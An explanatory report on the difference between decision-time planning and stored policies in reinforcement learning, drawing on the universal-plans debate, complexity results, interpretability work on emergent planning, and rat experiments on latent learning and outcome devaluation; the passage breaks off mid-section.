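# Planning at decision time and policies stored in learned weights

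## What is the difference between planning and following a stored policy?

An agent can choose an action by planning or by following a stored policy. To plan, it predicts the results of several courses of action and takes the one with the best predicted result. A stored policy is a rule, learned earlier, that gives an action for each situation without this comparison. A chess player plans when calculating variations at the board and follows a stored policy when playing a memorised opening. AI researchers, psychologists and neuroscientists all study this difference, under various names, and most capable agents, including people, use both methods.

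Planning and following a stored policy differ in what the agent keeps in memory and what it works out when it must choose. The two methods can produce the same behaviour for long stretches, so an observer can learn very little about how an agent picked the right road from watching it take that road.

### States, values and two equations

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from rewards. A *state* is the situation the agent is in. An *action* takes it from one state to the next and brings a reward or a penalty. The *goal* may be to reach a particular state or simply to get as much reward as possible. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives an action for each state. A *world model*, M, is whatever the agent uses to predict the next state and reward from a state and an action. A *value function* estimates how well things will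 go from some point on. V(s) is the estimate for being in state s, and Q(s, a) is the estimate for taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. A *heuristic* is any rule or estimate that takes little computation and is usually right in the situations that produced it, so a learned value function is one kind of heuristic. *Model-Based RL*, a set of McGill University lecture slides, pairs the value function with intuition, the model with thinking and the policy with habit.

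The simplest stored policy built on a value function is the greedy one:

π(s) = argmaxₐ Q(s, a)

Here "argmaxₐ" means "the action a that makes the following quantity largest". The agent looks up one stored number for each available action and takes the action with the highest number. Some policies skip this comparison and use a trained network to turn the state directly into an action.

A planner solves a different problem. From the current state s₁ it looks for the whole sequence of actions with the best predicted return:

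(a₁, …, aₙ) = argmax [ r(s₁, a₁) + γ·r(s₂, a₂) + … + γⁿ⁻¹·r(sₙ, aₙ) + γⁿ·V(sₙ₊₁) ]

The model predicts each new state from the previous state and action, sᵢ₊₁ = M(sᵢ, aᵢ), and also predicts the rewards r. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The last term estimates the rewards beyond the n steps the planner looks ahead, and is unnecessary if the planner looks ahead all the way to the goal. If the model gives several possible outcomes for an action, the planner averages over them.

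A greedy policy also compares options, and Q(s, a) is a kind of forecast. But earlier learning fixed each of those values, and the agent looks them up without working out which states would follow each action. A planner works out those states when it decides, to compare the possible futures.

### One road network, worked both ways

A traveller starts at S and wants to reach G as cheaply as possible. Five two-way roads connect the places: S–A costs 1, A–G costs 1, S–B costs 2, B–G costs 2, and B–C costs 1. No other road connects to C, so C is a dead end.

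A planner has the five costs and the name of the goal. At S, it adds up the route through A (1 + 1 = 2) and the route through B (2 + 2 = 4). It may also start on S–B–C, but it can drop that route unfinished because the total is already 3, more than the complete route through A. It then takes the road to A because that route has the lowest total.

A traveller with a stored policy has three entries: from S go to A, from A go to G, and from B go to G. At S, the traveller reads the first entry and takes the same road to A, without adding anything up.

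| | Planner | Stored table |
|---|---|---|
| In memory | Five road costs and the goal | Three entries: S→A, A→G, B→G |
| Work at S | Compares S–A–G (2) with S–B–G (4) | Reads one entry |
| Work at A | Compares A–G (1) with A–S–B–G (5) | Reads one entry |
| Answer at C | Works out C–B–G, cost 3 | None |

The table contains no costs and doesn't mark G as the goal; G is just where the arrows end. Somebody (or some learning process) used the reasons for going to A when filling in the table, but the table doesn't store them. That is why a lookup takes so little computation, and why a change in the roads or the destination affects the two travellers so differently, as a later section explains. The missing entry for C is a smaller gap. Nobody who starts at S and follows the table ever reaches C, so training that consisted only of such trips would never have filled it in.

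### Fixed paths, recomputed paths and planning between trips

Once the planner has found the route S–A–G, it can store the route and follow it without planning again. But if it misses the turn and ends up at B, the next stored instruction, "take the road from A to G", is useless. A planner that plans again from B compares B–G, at 2, with the route back through S and A, at 4, and goes directly to G. The stored table also gives the right move, because it has an entry for B.

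An agent can handle mishaps if it checks the actual state before each action. A stored policy such as a table does this, and so does a planner that keeps replanning. Both handle mishaps better than a plan made once and never checked again. Engineers call this kind of replanning model-predictive control. The planner plans several steps, takes the first, observes the result and plans again. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (Millidge, 2022), a post written at the AI safety company Conjecture, describes this as the usual form of planning in model-based reinforcement learning. A comment on the post attributes this to small errors in the model or the actions, which grow so fast that a long plan soon stops matching what happens.

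An agent can also plan when it does not have to choose an action. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the two cases by what the computation produces. *Decision-time planning* produces one action for the current state. The agent usually runs its model forward from that state, estimates values locally, acts, and discards the estimates. *Background planning* improves a stored value function. The agent simulates experience from all over the state space, often far from its current state, and when it has to act, it only looks up the stored values.

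The road network can also illustrate background planning. Suppose the traveller remembers the roads from earlier trips and keeps an estimate, for each road out of each town, of the total cost of reaching G by that road. Every estimate starts at 100, a placeholder for an unknown cost. In the evening, the traveller replays roads from memory and overwrites the old estimates. Road A–G costs 1 and ends at the goal, so its estimate becomes 1. The estimate for B–G becomes 2. For S–A, the traveller adds the road's own cost to the lowest estimate at A, which gives 1 + 1 = 2. The same step for S–B gives 2 + 2 = 4. The best entry at S is now "go to A". The traveller has done the same sums that the planner did at S, but did them the night before and kept the results.

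An agent that learns a world model as it goes and uses it to improve its stored behaviour follows the Dyna design, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton described in 1990. The order of the replay matters even in this small case. If the traveller had started with S–A, the sum would have been 1 + 100, and the traveller would have had to redo it later. *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning* compares directions of simulation in larger problems and reports that when an agent uses a model to update a stored policy or value function, planning backward can work better than planning forward, although forward planning seems to be more common. The paper also finds that forward planning can work better when the agent uses it at decision time, to choose its immediate behaviour.

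The line between background planning and decision-time planning isn't perfectly sharp. Zhao (2025), in the doctoral thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, defines background planning as planning that doesn't immediately improve the agent's next decision. This definition handles most cases, but a Dyna-style agent could pause at S, replay the roads around S, and then act on the entry it has just changed. Its next decision improves at once, as in decision-time planning, and the result stays in memory, as in background planning. From here on, "planning" means decision-time planning, whether or not the agent also keeps the results.

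### Why there is a spectrum

A planner doesn't have to search all the way to the goal. Suppose the traveller at S has a stored estimate of the remaining cost from each neighbouring town, 1 from A and 2 from B. The traveller then needs to look only one road ahead, comparing a total of 1 + 1 = 2 through A with 2 + 2 = 4 through B. This gives the same answer as before, but only the first half of the route is worked out at decision time, and the cost of the second half comes from memory. If the stored estimates are wrong, the totals will be wrong too, even if the planner adds correctly.

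Alver and Precup describe a range of ways to mix planning with a stored policy. At one end, the agent simulates taking each possible first action and then following its existing policy, and it picks the first action with the best result. This involves no real search and amounts to one round of improvement on the existing policy. At the other end, the agent searches exhaustively, so its existing policy doesn't affect the result. Most modern planners fall somewhere in between, searching a certain distance and then using stored values or a stored policy to judge what lies beyond.

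Besides varying the amount of search, designers can vary how much of the world model and search procedure they build by hand. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) sort agents on this basis in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. AlphaZero, the board-game program, has a known model (the rules of the game) and a handcrafted search. Its successor MuZero learns the model but keeps the handcrafted search. An agent named Thinker learns both. The agent that Bush and colleagues study has neither an explicit model nor an explicit search procedure, only a recurrent network trained to act well. They present evidence that this agent plans, and if it does, the planner is in the weights.

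Storing a policy in learned weights doesn't rule out planning. The weights of a policy network might encode many reflexes, or a procedure that compares possible futures each time the network runs. Knowing that an agent acts by passing its observations through a network therefore isn't enough to tell whether it plans.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

Millidge's post offers another pair of terms for much the same contrast. *Direct optimisation* attacks the particular problem at hand, there and then. *Amortised optimisation* pays in advance: training fits a function to many problems and their solutions, and each new problem then costs just one cheap evaluation. Accountants amortise a purchase by spreading its cost over many years of use, and the training bill here spreads over many decisions in the same way. Adapting a simplification that a reader suggested under the post, for a situation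 x, possible answers y and a loss L that measures how bad an answer is:

Direct: answer(x) = argmin over y of L(x, y)

Amortised: answer(x) = f(x; φ), where training has already chosen the parameters φ to make f match good answers across a dataset

Planners and stored policies respond differently to extra computing power. According to Millidge, a direct optimiser with unlimited computation finds the best answer to the problem, while an amortised one finds the best possible summary of its training data, which may not give the best answer. Suppose a network is trained on the logs of drivers who always went from S through B. More computation makes it imitate those drivers more closely, so it goes through B at a cost of 4. A planner with a correct map finds the route that costs 2 without any logs.

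One commenter fairly objected that reinforcement learners aren't limited to a fixed set of logs. With unlimited computation and a simulator, such an agent would gather unlimited experience, including trips through A, and its stored policy would be correct. Millidge's limit seems to hold for a learner with a fixed dataset, but it is less convincing as a claim about stored policies in general. The post groups imitation learning and reinforcement learning together as "amortised" without much discussion of how they differ.

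The terms also don't match exactly the older division between model-based agents, which have an explicit world model, and model-free ones, which don't. Millidge calls the two divisions closely related. But a Dyna agent, which has a model and uses it constantly, is amortised in how it picks its next action, because it still acts by lookup.

Direct optimisation includes more than planning. Another commenter gives the example of a reward model, a network that scores a language model's answers. Developers can have the language model write many answers and keep the one with the highest score, which is direct optimisation. Or they can train the language model until it tends to write high-scoring answers at the first attempt, which is amortised optimisation. Picking the highest-scoring answer doesn't require predicting what will happen after it is sent. Planning is direct optimisation in which the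 candidates are courses of action and the score depends on their predicted outcomes.

In practice, systems combine planning with a stored policy. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, searches at every move, but uses learned networks to prioritise moves and estimate how promising a position is. Millidge expects advanced AI to be a hybrid that relies mostly on its amortised part, the stored policy, and says the same of people. They act from habit when a task is familiar or they are distracted, and can plan when a task is new and they have the energy.

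### Selection and control

An earlier essay, *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019), draws a different distinction, between two kinds of process that people call "optimisers". A *selection* process can try any candidate, see how good it is, and try again, and only the final output matters. Demski's example is simulated annealing, a standard search algorithm. A *control* process gets one run. A heat-seeking missile, for example, uses its sensors to steer along a single path, where every adjustment matters and it can't go back to try another.

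The planner and the table-follower are both controllers in this sense because both act in the world, but only the planner has a selection process inside it. At S, it tries both routes on its map, which takes only computing time, and then drives one of them. Demski treats chess programs the same way. Each move they play is final, but they choose it by searching through many moves they never play. We can therefore judge a planner in two ways. It did well as a selector if it found the best route on the map, but it did well as a controller only if the trip went well, which more searching can't ensure if the map is wrong.

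The essay also helps distinguish having a world model from planning, which are often confused. A guided missile may use a simple model to predict where its target is heading and feed that prediction into a fixed steering formula. Demski admits to not knowing how real missiles work, but such a design is certainly possible, and it predicts the future without comparing any alternatives. A thermostat does even less, since it only corrects deviations from its target.

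Selection also happens earlier, when controllers are being made. Evolution tries out many genomes, and gradient descent (the usual way to train a network) goes through many settings of the weights. The result can be a pure controller that never considers an alternative. So a well-adapted policy is evidence that selection happened somewhere, though quite possibly not inside the agent. Demski describes selection and control as conceptual clusters without a formal definition, and ends the essay still somewhat confused about the distinction. It seems most useful for asking where and when a particular system compares alternatives.

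### What counts as planning?

Definitions of planning differ mostly in breadth. Alver and Precup's formal definition is about the broadest. It counts as planning any procedure that takes a model and a policy and returns a policy that is better according to the model, which includes background planning. Bush and colleagues use a narrower definition, in which an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. A plan here is a sequence of possible future actions. The agent must predict consequences in some way, but they don't require an explicit world model, because that would rule out model-free agents by definition and leave nothing to investigate. They deliberately exclude background planning.

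They point out that their account is close to older ones. Classical AI treats planning as a search for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal. They also cite a definition from neuroscience, due to Mattar and Lengyel, that describes planning as selecting an action or a sequence of actions based on how desirable the outcomes are. These definitions can disagree about what counts as planning. On a loose reading, the neuroscience definition might include following a greedy policy, since a Q-value measures how desirable an action's outcome is. The requirement that an agent form plans, meaning sequences that could be right or wrong step by step, excludes the greedy policy.

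The hardest case to classify is a system that can't think for longer. AlphaGo without its search is a network that turns a board position into a move in one pass through its layers, so extra time doesn't change the move. Some people who work on AI risk take this as decisive evidence that it doesn't plan, because they think a planner can find a better move by considering more continuations, without any new learning. Others require only that something like simulation takes place and that the output depends on it in the right way. One pass through a network could meet this test in principle, but the number of layers limits how many steps the simulation can have. A handful of layers seems very few compared with a person who thinks for minutes at perhaps a hundred sequential steps a second.

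The strict test combines two requirements. The first is that more time to think should improve the agent's current choice. The second is that thinking about a problem should make the agent better at it next time, which an experimenter could check by presenting the same position twice. People normally meet both. A chess program that wipes its memory after every move meets only the first, and it would be odd to deny that it plans. The second looks more like a test of whether an agent learns from its own planning, which is worth knowing but separate from whether it plans.

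Even improvement with extra thinking time fails as a definition of planning. On the road network, a planner has finished planning once it has compared two routes, and ten more minutes won't find a third worth taking. A program that uses a small table when time is short and a larger, more accurate one otherwise would improve with extra time but never plan. Gains from extra time are better treated as a symptom of planning, common when the problem is too big to search completely. Bush and colleagues treat them this way. Their agent solves more puzzles when forced to wait for a few steps before its first move, and they call this planning-like behaviour, a reason to look inside the network. It isn't one of their three conditions, and a system that can't think for longer could still meet all three.

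## Why not store the right action for every situation?

The traveller's table had no entry for the dead end at C, but adding one would take only a moment. With an entry for every town, the table would give the same answers as the planner, only faster, as long as the roads and the destination stayed the same. In the late 1980s, AI researchers argued about whether a robot could act from a complete set of responses prepared in advance.

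### Universal plans

Schoppers (1987) proposed this in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*. Programmers had previously written quick, reactive behaviour for robots by hand. Schoppers described a way to generate it automatically. Classical planners worked from a given starting state, but his planner took only the goal. Because the starting state wasn't fixed and later events were unpredictable, the planner had to specify a reaction for each situation that might arise. Events would then determine which reactions the robot used. He called the result a *universal plan*, which in this report's terms is a stored policy filled in by a planner instead of by learning.

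His example was a table of toy blocks and a baby who knocks them down or moves them. A fixed sequence of moves fails once the baby disturbs the blocks, but a universal plan includes an action for whatever arrangement the baby leaves.

Two years later, Ginsberg attacked the proposal in *Universal Planning: An (Almost) Universally Bad Idea*. He defined a universal plan as any function from possible situations to actions that the agent can carry out immediately, so "stop and think" doesn't count as an action. He was willing to ignore the computation needed to work out all the entries, but objected to the size of the plan the robot would have to store.

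### The counting argument

Suppose a robot has 20 on/off sensors and every combination of readings can occur. That gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 situations. If the robot has two actions to choose from in each situation, there are 2^1,048,576 possible policies. Now suppose the controller has to fit into 24,000 bits, enough for a tiny neural network with 750 weights of 32 bits each. Whatever coding scheme the designers choose, 24,000 bits can represent at most 2^24,000 different policies, or one in every 2^1,024,576.

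Ginsberg did the count for circuits made of simple logic gates, each with two inputs. For n sensors and a on/off outputs:

number of universal plans = (2ᵃ)^(2ⁿ)

number of circuits with g gates ≤ 16ᵍ · (g + n)^(2g + a)

The second formula holds because there are 16 types of gate, and each gate input and circuit output can come from any gate or sensor. With 20 sensors and one output, 1,000 gates allow just under 2^24,000 circuits, which is the limit in the example above. The number of circuits doesn't reach the number of policies until there are about 31,000 gates, or about 20 million with 30 sensors.

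A robot with 20 sensors can store its whole table in 128 kilobytes, so it doesn't need a cleverly designed circuit. But with 50 sensors the table takes up about 140 terabytes, and with 100 it has more than 10³⁰ entries.

Ginsberg also considered whether an approximate controller would be enough. He answered that, in general, even deciding whether to act at all takes an exponentially large circuit. Tolerating mistakes doesn't help much either. For almost every policy on 20 sensors, even the best 24,000-bit controller chooses the wrong action in at least 41% of situations, compared with about 50% for a coin toss.

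### Useful policies are not random

The claim about "almost every policy" may not hold for the useful ones, because counting all the policies doesn't show how many gates those take. Most of the 2^1,048,576 policies are like long lists of coin tosses, where the right action in one situation is no guide to the right action in a similar one. Nobody would want a robot to follow one of these. "Switch on the lamp when sensor 7 is off" is also one of the 2^1,048,576 policies, and it takes a single gate.

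Chapman (1989) objected in *Penguins Can Make Cake* that the same counting argument would rule out vision, because an arbitrary function of an image's pixels also needs an exponentially large circuit. It would also rule out business data processing. Both tasks are feasible because they have structure. Many conceivable inputs never occur, and the rest fall into groups that can be treated the same way.

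Ginsberg had expected this kind of answer and gave examples in which he saw no such structure. One was stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", starting from any of more than 9! = 362,880 arrangements. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson had produced a universal plan for this, but it used special sensors, including one that reported how much of the word was already built. Ginsberg thought the hard part of the problem was working out what these sensors reported. In the extreme case, a sensor could report "take action 1 now". Another example was chess, where moving one piece by a single square can completely change the best move. A universal plan for chess also needs a reply to every possible move by the opponent, including bad moves that never get played.

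Chapman replied with a program called Blockhead, which he had written in a day. Chapman shows it copying a stack in a scene with 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ possible arrangements, and reports that it acts correctly in all of them. Its central circuit has 152 gates. A separate visual system keeps a few markers on points in the scene, moves them when the circuit directs it to, and reports what lies under them. To copy a stack, Blockhead goes through a short routine:

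- It marks the bottom block of the stack to be copied.
- It finds another block with the same letter and marks it.
- It moves a third marker up from that block to the top of whatever is piled on it, puts the top block on the table, and repeats this until the block it wants is clear.
- It puts that block in place on the new stack, moves the first marker up by one block, and starts again with the next letter.

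The circuit is small because it ignores nearly all the differences between arrangements. It doesn't matter which blocks are on top of the target block, since they all go on the table.

Blockhead is a counterexample to the claim that a huge number of situations always requires a huge controller. But its 152 gates don't include the visual system, which can find a block with a given letter in one operation and, in this program, reads the positions of the blocks directly from memory instead of from an image. Chapman argues that, apart from reading letters, these visual operations are general-purpose and resemble ones that people have. That seems a fair answer to the complaint about Nilsson's sensors. The markers also give Blockhead a small memory, so it isn't strictly a function from current sensor readings to actions, and Ginsberg's count covers only such functions.

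Blockhead also doesn't try to save moves. It takes any block with the right letter, even one at the bottom of a heap. This makes the problem far easier. Gupta and Nau (1991) proved in *Complexity Results for Blocks-World Planning* that finding the shortest plan for rearranging blocks is NP-hard, which means roughly that no known method is fast in every case.

Schoppers's paper *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989) describes his universal plans as caches, which store ready answers for whole classes of situations. A cache saves time but takes up space. Schoppers disliked both extremes of this trade-off, but thought it worth using more space than Ginsberg would.

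By the end of the debate, the two sides were closer than the title of the original attack suggests. In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, Ginsberg (1989) distinguishes plans that specify an action for every situation from caches that cover only some, and says that all three authors seem to accept the distinction. He had never objected to preparing for likely events, or even "vaguely likely" ones, but he insisted that an agent must plan when other situations arise, or its abilities will stay limited by what its designers foresaw. Nilsson had suggested making "plan" one of the entries in the table. Ginsberg agreed that this would work, although he thought it turned universal planning into a problem of data compression. Chapman rejected such hybrids as combining the worst of both approaches, a judgement that looks wrong now that game programs such as AlphaGo have succeeded by combining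 search with stored estimates.

### Simple rules without a small, fast policy

Neither the count nor Blockhead settles whether sensible problems have compact policies. Showing that some do not requires describing a problem with short rules and proving that no small controller handles it. Computer scientists have done this, but their proofs rest on unproven assumptions.

In this field, "small" and "fast" mean *polynomial*, so the size or running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size n, such as n³. The class NP contains the problems whose solutions are quick to check, even if they are slow to find. P/poly contains the problems that small circuits can solve, with one circuit for each input size. These circuits only have to exist, however hard they would be to find. Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems lie outside P/poly. If they are wrong, the polynomial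 hierarchy, a series of apparently harder and harder classes built on NP, collapses to its second level, which would surprise nearly everyone.

Under this assumption, Selman (1994) proved a theorem in *Near-Optimal Plans, Tractability, and Reactivity* that Jonsson and Backstrom restate in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*: for some blocks-world goal, no small and fast universal plan always produces the shortest sequence of moves. Blockhead is consistent with this theorem because its sequences needn't be the shortest.

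Jonsson and Backstrom then dropped the requirement for short sequences and required only that the universal plan reach the goal whenever the goal is reachable. They built a planning problem out of 3-SAT, a standard puzzle that asks whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies every clause in a list. A typical clause is "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". In the planning version, the agent permanently sets each variable and ticks off the clauses that its choices satisfy. The goal is to have every possible clause ticked. Clauses that aren't part of a given puzzle start out ticked, so the starting state determines which puzzle the agent faces.

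A single universal plan for this goal would have to solve every 3-SAT puzzle with n variables. If the plan were small and fast, 3-SAT would be in P/poly. So would every other problem in NP, since each can be converted into 3-SAT, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. This difficulty arises even though no solution here takes more than 8n³ + 2n steps. Selman briefly studied whether giving the agent some memory, as Chapman did, would help, but Jonsson and Backstrom call his results "not encouraging".

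Some problems have no compact policy, even when the problem itself is fixed. *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics*, by Allender, Arora and colleagues, showed this in 2002, assuming that PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory in any amount of time, isn't contained in P/poly. This assumption is weaker than the one about NP, because PSPACE includes NP. More training can't find a compact policy for these problems, as it might if the policy were like the colouring of a map, which is short to write down but may take very long to find.

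The construction by Allender and colleagues starts from a conversation between Arthur, who has little computing power but can toss coins, and Merlin, who has unlimited computing power. Merlin tries to convince Arthur that some claim is true. Earlier work had shown that, for every PSPACE problem, Arthur can question Merlin in a way that lets Merlin always convince him of true claims but almost never of false ones. The construction turns this conversation into a decision problem. The state is the entire contents of Arthur's memory, written in bits. The agent plays Merlin and sends a 0 or a 1 on each of Merlin's turns. It gets a reward only if Arthur accepts the claim. In each step of Arthur's computation, how a bit changes depends on only a few other bits, so the world model is short.

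If a small circuit could play Merlin well, a computer could use it to simulate the conversation many times with little computation and see whether Arthur ever accepts. That would settle a PSPACE problem with a small circuit, which the assumption rules out. So no small circuit playing Merlin can earn even a polynomially small share of the best possible reward. Boolean circuits can imitate any standard neural network, so no network of moderate size can do it either, however long it is trained. Allender and colleagues add that for some problems, every small policy does badly in a substantial share of states. This proves that short rules don't guarantee a compact policy, though playing Merlin is very different from a task like stacking blocks with a robot.

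### A policy with two million pieces

A problem with just one number as its state and two actions can already be awkward for neural networks. In the example constructed by Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the state s lies between 0 and 1, and it helps to write it in binary, such as 0.10110. Here H is the number of steps for which rewards matter much:

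action 0: next state = 2s, dropping any whole part

action 1: next state = 2s + 2⁻ᴴ, dropping any whole part

Doubling a binary number moves all its digits one place to the left. The reward at each step is the first digit after the binary point, minus a small penalty if the agent takes action 1. The agent's goal is therefore to get as many 1s as possible into first place. Apart from causing carries, it can only flip the digit that lands in place H.

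When H = 4 and s = 0.10110, action 0 leads to 0.0110, and action 1 leads to 0.0111, which is 0.0001 higher. The new 1 in fourth place reaches first place three steps later and earns a reward larger than the penalty for action 1. If the fifth digit of s had been 1, action 0 would have been better. In general, the best policy takes action 1 exactly when digit H + 1 of s is 0.

That rule fits in one sentence, but its graph switches repeatedly between the two actions across the whole range of s. The graph has 2ᴴ⁺¹ pieces, which is 32 for H = 4 and 2,097,152 for H = 20. The world model needs at most three straight pieces for each action. Dong and colleagues prove that a policy made of straight pieces can earn at least 92% of the best reward only if the number of pieces grows exponentially with H. A network with a fixed number of layers can represent such a policy only if its width grows faster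 than any polynomial in H.

The example depends on the fixed number of layers. A network whose depth grows with H could double the number once per layer and get very close to the best policy, and a program that can read binary digits would need only one line. So the example shows a mismatch between this policy and shallow networks, a much weaker finding than Allender and colleagues' result, in which no small circuit exists. It also shows how planning can make up for a limited stored estimate. If an agent plans k steps ahead and then relies on a stored Q-function, its policy can have 2ᵏ times as many pieces as the Q-function, because each planning step does some of the doubling that the network lacks the layers for.

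Dong and colleagues also generated simple piecewise-linear worlds partly or wholly at random and found that a sizable fraction had complicated Q-functions, so their constructed example is not a rare exception. On the constructed and random problems, several standard algorithms, including some that used a learned world model only for background planning, failed to reach the best reward even with plenty of data. Agents that planned with the model at decision time solved the problems. On MuJoCo, a set of simulated robot tasks, adding a short planner to already trained agents raised their scores, and on the humanoid task it beat the best earlier result. The robot results fit the theory but are weaker evidence for it, because planning would also help if a good stored policy existed and training had failed to find it.

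A policy can also be simpler than a model of the world. Dong and colleagues note that a world may be very hard to predict in ways that do not affect reward. A robot that sorts parcels beside a television does not need to model the programmes, so its policy can be simple, but a complete model of the room would be enormous.

Later work compares how hard it is to represent a world model, a policy and a value function. *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) describes a broad class of problems in which circuits of fixed depth can represent the world model at small size but need exponential size for the best Q-function. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) suggests that this gap may not be significant, and builds 3-SAT into a class of decision problems to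 get a larger one. In that class, the model is easy to represent, but computing either the best policy or its values is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in NP. The paper also describes a class in which the model and the best policy are both easy and only the values are hard. Storing actions directly can therefore be much easier than storing an estimate of how good each action is.

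### Exchanging memory for time

Ginsberg noticed that his counting argument applied to planners too, since a computer running a planning program is also a collection of gates. If the program, its world model and its goal have to fit into 24,000 bits, they can produce at most 2^24,000 policies, the same limit as for any other controller of that size. He still thought planning could work because he had an intuition that people manage to figure out what to do, but he admitted that this depends on the world being fairly predictable. Chapman quoted this admission in reply, because a predictable world may also allow compact stored policies.

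The main difference between planning and using a stored policy is how long each takes to choose an action. If the planner, the model and the goal are short, the planner's policy also has a short description, but working out a single action from it may take a very long time. If the planner were fast in every situation, engineers could build its computation into one moderately sized circuit (which might still count as planning by the previous section's definitions), and the agent could use that circuit instead of a table. So a problem with no small circuit for choosing good actions also has no compact planner that is always fast.

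Jonsson and Backstrom show that universal plans trade size against time. If size is unlimited, a universal plan can be an enormous decision tree that stores an action for every state, and the agent finds the right action quickly by checking one fact after another. If time is unlimited, it can be a short program that searches for a shortest plan before every action. This program needs only a moderate amount of memory, but a search may take exponential time. Both versions reach the goal from every state where that is possible. If the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse, as is usually assumed, no universal plan that does this for their 3-SAT problem can be both small and fast.

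A table that stores an action for every combination of readings from 100 on/off sensors has about 10³⁰ entries. A planner that tries every setting of 100 variables in a 3-SAT puzzle may also have to check about 10³⁰ settings. Good algorithms skip most of the settings in many puzzles, but no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

Planning can still be better than storing every action, because a planner does the work only for situations that come up. A robot that makes a million decisions in its working life meets at most a million of those 10³⁰ situations, but a complete table needs an action for every one because nobody knows beforehand which ones the robot will meet. The planner can also stop early when it finds an action that is good enough. However, training may not produce a compact planner, even where one exists. Planning has the greatest advantage when an agent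 will meet only a tiny fraction of the possible situations, nobody can predict which ones, and the agent has time to think when it meets them.

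## Where does planning succeed when stored heuristics fail?

A table with an entry for every town can still go wrong if something changes after the traveller has filled it in. One argument for planning starts from this weakness:

1. Learning fits a heuristic to situations the agent has already met.
2. Some new situations combine familiar parts in a new way, and in some of these the heuristic's action is wrong.
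3. A planner with a correct model of the parts can work out what the new combination leads to, so it can still find a good action.

If the premises are true, planning succeeds in some situations where a heuristic fails. The premises do not support the claim that planning works whenever a heuristic fails, or that it adds nothing when the heuristic works. Both would have to be true for planning to be useful *precisely* where learned heuristics fail.

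### Closing a road and moving the goal

Suppose the road A–G in the first section's network closes, and the traveller hears about it before leaving S. A traveller who plans removes that road from the map and takes S–B–G, at a cost of 4. A traveller who follows the stored table still goes to A, where the next entry is the closed road. Storing cost estimates instead of directions wouldn't help, because the estimate for going through A would stay at 2 until somebody recalculated it.

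Now suppose A–G is open but the goal moves from G to C. The planner takes C as its new destination and finds S–B–C, at a cost of 3. The table has no route to C because all its entries lead to G.

A bigger table could include new destinations by having an entry for each pair of current town and destination. With five towns and four possible destinations from each, that makes 20 entries. To cover road closures as well, the table would need 640 entries, because each of the five roads can be open or closed, which makes 32 combinations. Every extra road doubles that number, while the planner needs only the map and a list of closures.

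A traveller who plans in the background could also repair the original table by replaying the roads overnight with A–G removed. This makes the animal experiments harder to interpret, because an animal that adapts to a change may have updated a stored policy before it had to choose.

### Rats in mazes

The psychologist Edward Tolman used rats to test whether animals learn more than a set of responses. In a study he published with Honzik in 1930, three groups of rats ran through a maze once a day. Group 1 always found food at the end and Group 2 never did. Group 3 found food only from the eleventh day, and soon afterwards it was making about as few errors as Group 1. Ormrod (2008) concludes that Group 3 must have learned just as much as Group 1 in the first ten days, although its behaviour hadn't shown it. Tolman called this *latent learning*.

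If rats learned only when food strengthened the responses that came before it, Group 3 would have learned nothing during its ten days without food in the maze. These rats seem to have learned the layout first and used it once they had a reason to, much as the planner can use its old map when the goal moves to C. But the result doesn't show when they worked out the route. A rat might have replayed the maze in memory after its first meal and stored which turns to take.

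Tolman's group also tested detours. The rats learned a route to food, and then the experimenters blocked it and offered a set of new paths. According to Public Radio East's *Of Rats and Men* (2013), rats that had learned only which responses were rewarded would probably take path 9 or 10, the ones most like the old route, while rats with something like a map would choose a path such as 6, which pointed towards the food. The rats chose a path towards the food.

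This is good evidence against a fixed sequence of responses, but a rat could choose path 6 without comparing routes, using only a sense of where the food is and a rule for heading that way. Scholars also disagree about how Tolman understood the "cognitive maps" in the 1948 article that summarised the study. Philosophers and psychologists often treat the article as an early break with behaviourism. *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* (Delmore, 2025) rejects this reading as a distortion based on later psychology.

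### Making the food worthless

Later experimenters found a cleaner way to separate planning from habit. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then *devalue* the pellets by letting the rats eat their fill of them or by making the rats ill after eating them. Finally, they give the rats the lever again but deliver no food, so the rats can't learn during the test that pressing now brings something unpleasant.

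A rat that has learned that pressing a lever brings pellets, and separately that the pellets are now bad, can combine the two facts if it plans, so it should press less. Drummond and Niv (2024) trace this prediction to Tolman's view that animals learn which outcome each action produces. That view also predicts that a rat should stop pressing if the lever no longer produces food. Edward Thorndike's rival theory, that reward strengthens a link between a situation and a response, implies that the rat will keep pressing, because nothing has weakened the link.

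The psychologists Adams and Dickinson ran experiments of this kind in the early 1980s, and the results supported both theories. After moderate training, rats pressed the lever less once the food had been devalued. After extensive training, which Adams studied in 1982, they kept pressing for food they no longer wanted.

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, also review experiments that damage parts of the rat brain. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region associated with habit, stay sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. Damage to the prelimbic cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, makes even moderately trained rats insensitive to it. Each system seems able to take over when the other is damaged.

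### When should a brain trust its habits?

Daw and colleagues proposed an explanation for the switch from planning to habit. In their model, a "tree" system plans by searching through the possible consequences of each action, and a "cache" system stores a value for each action. Both systems estimate the probability that an action will eventually lead to reward, and both track how uncertain their estimates are. The animal uses the more certain one:

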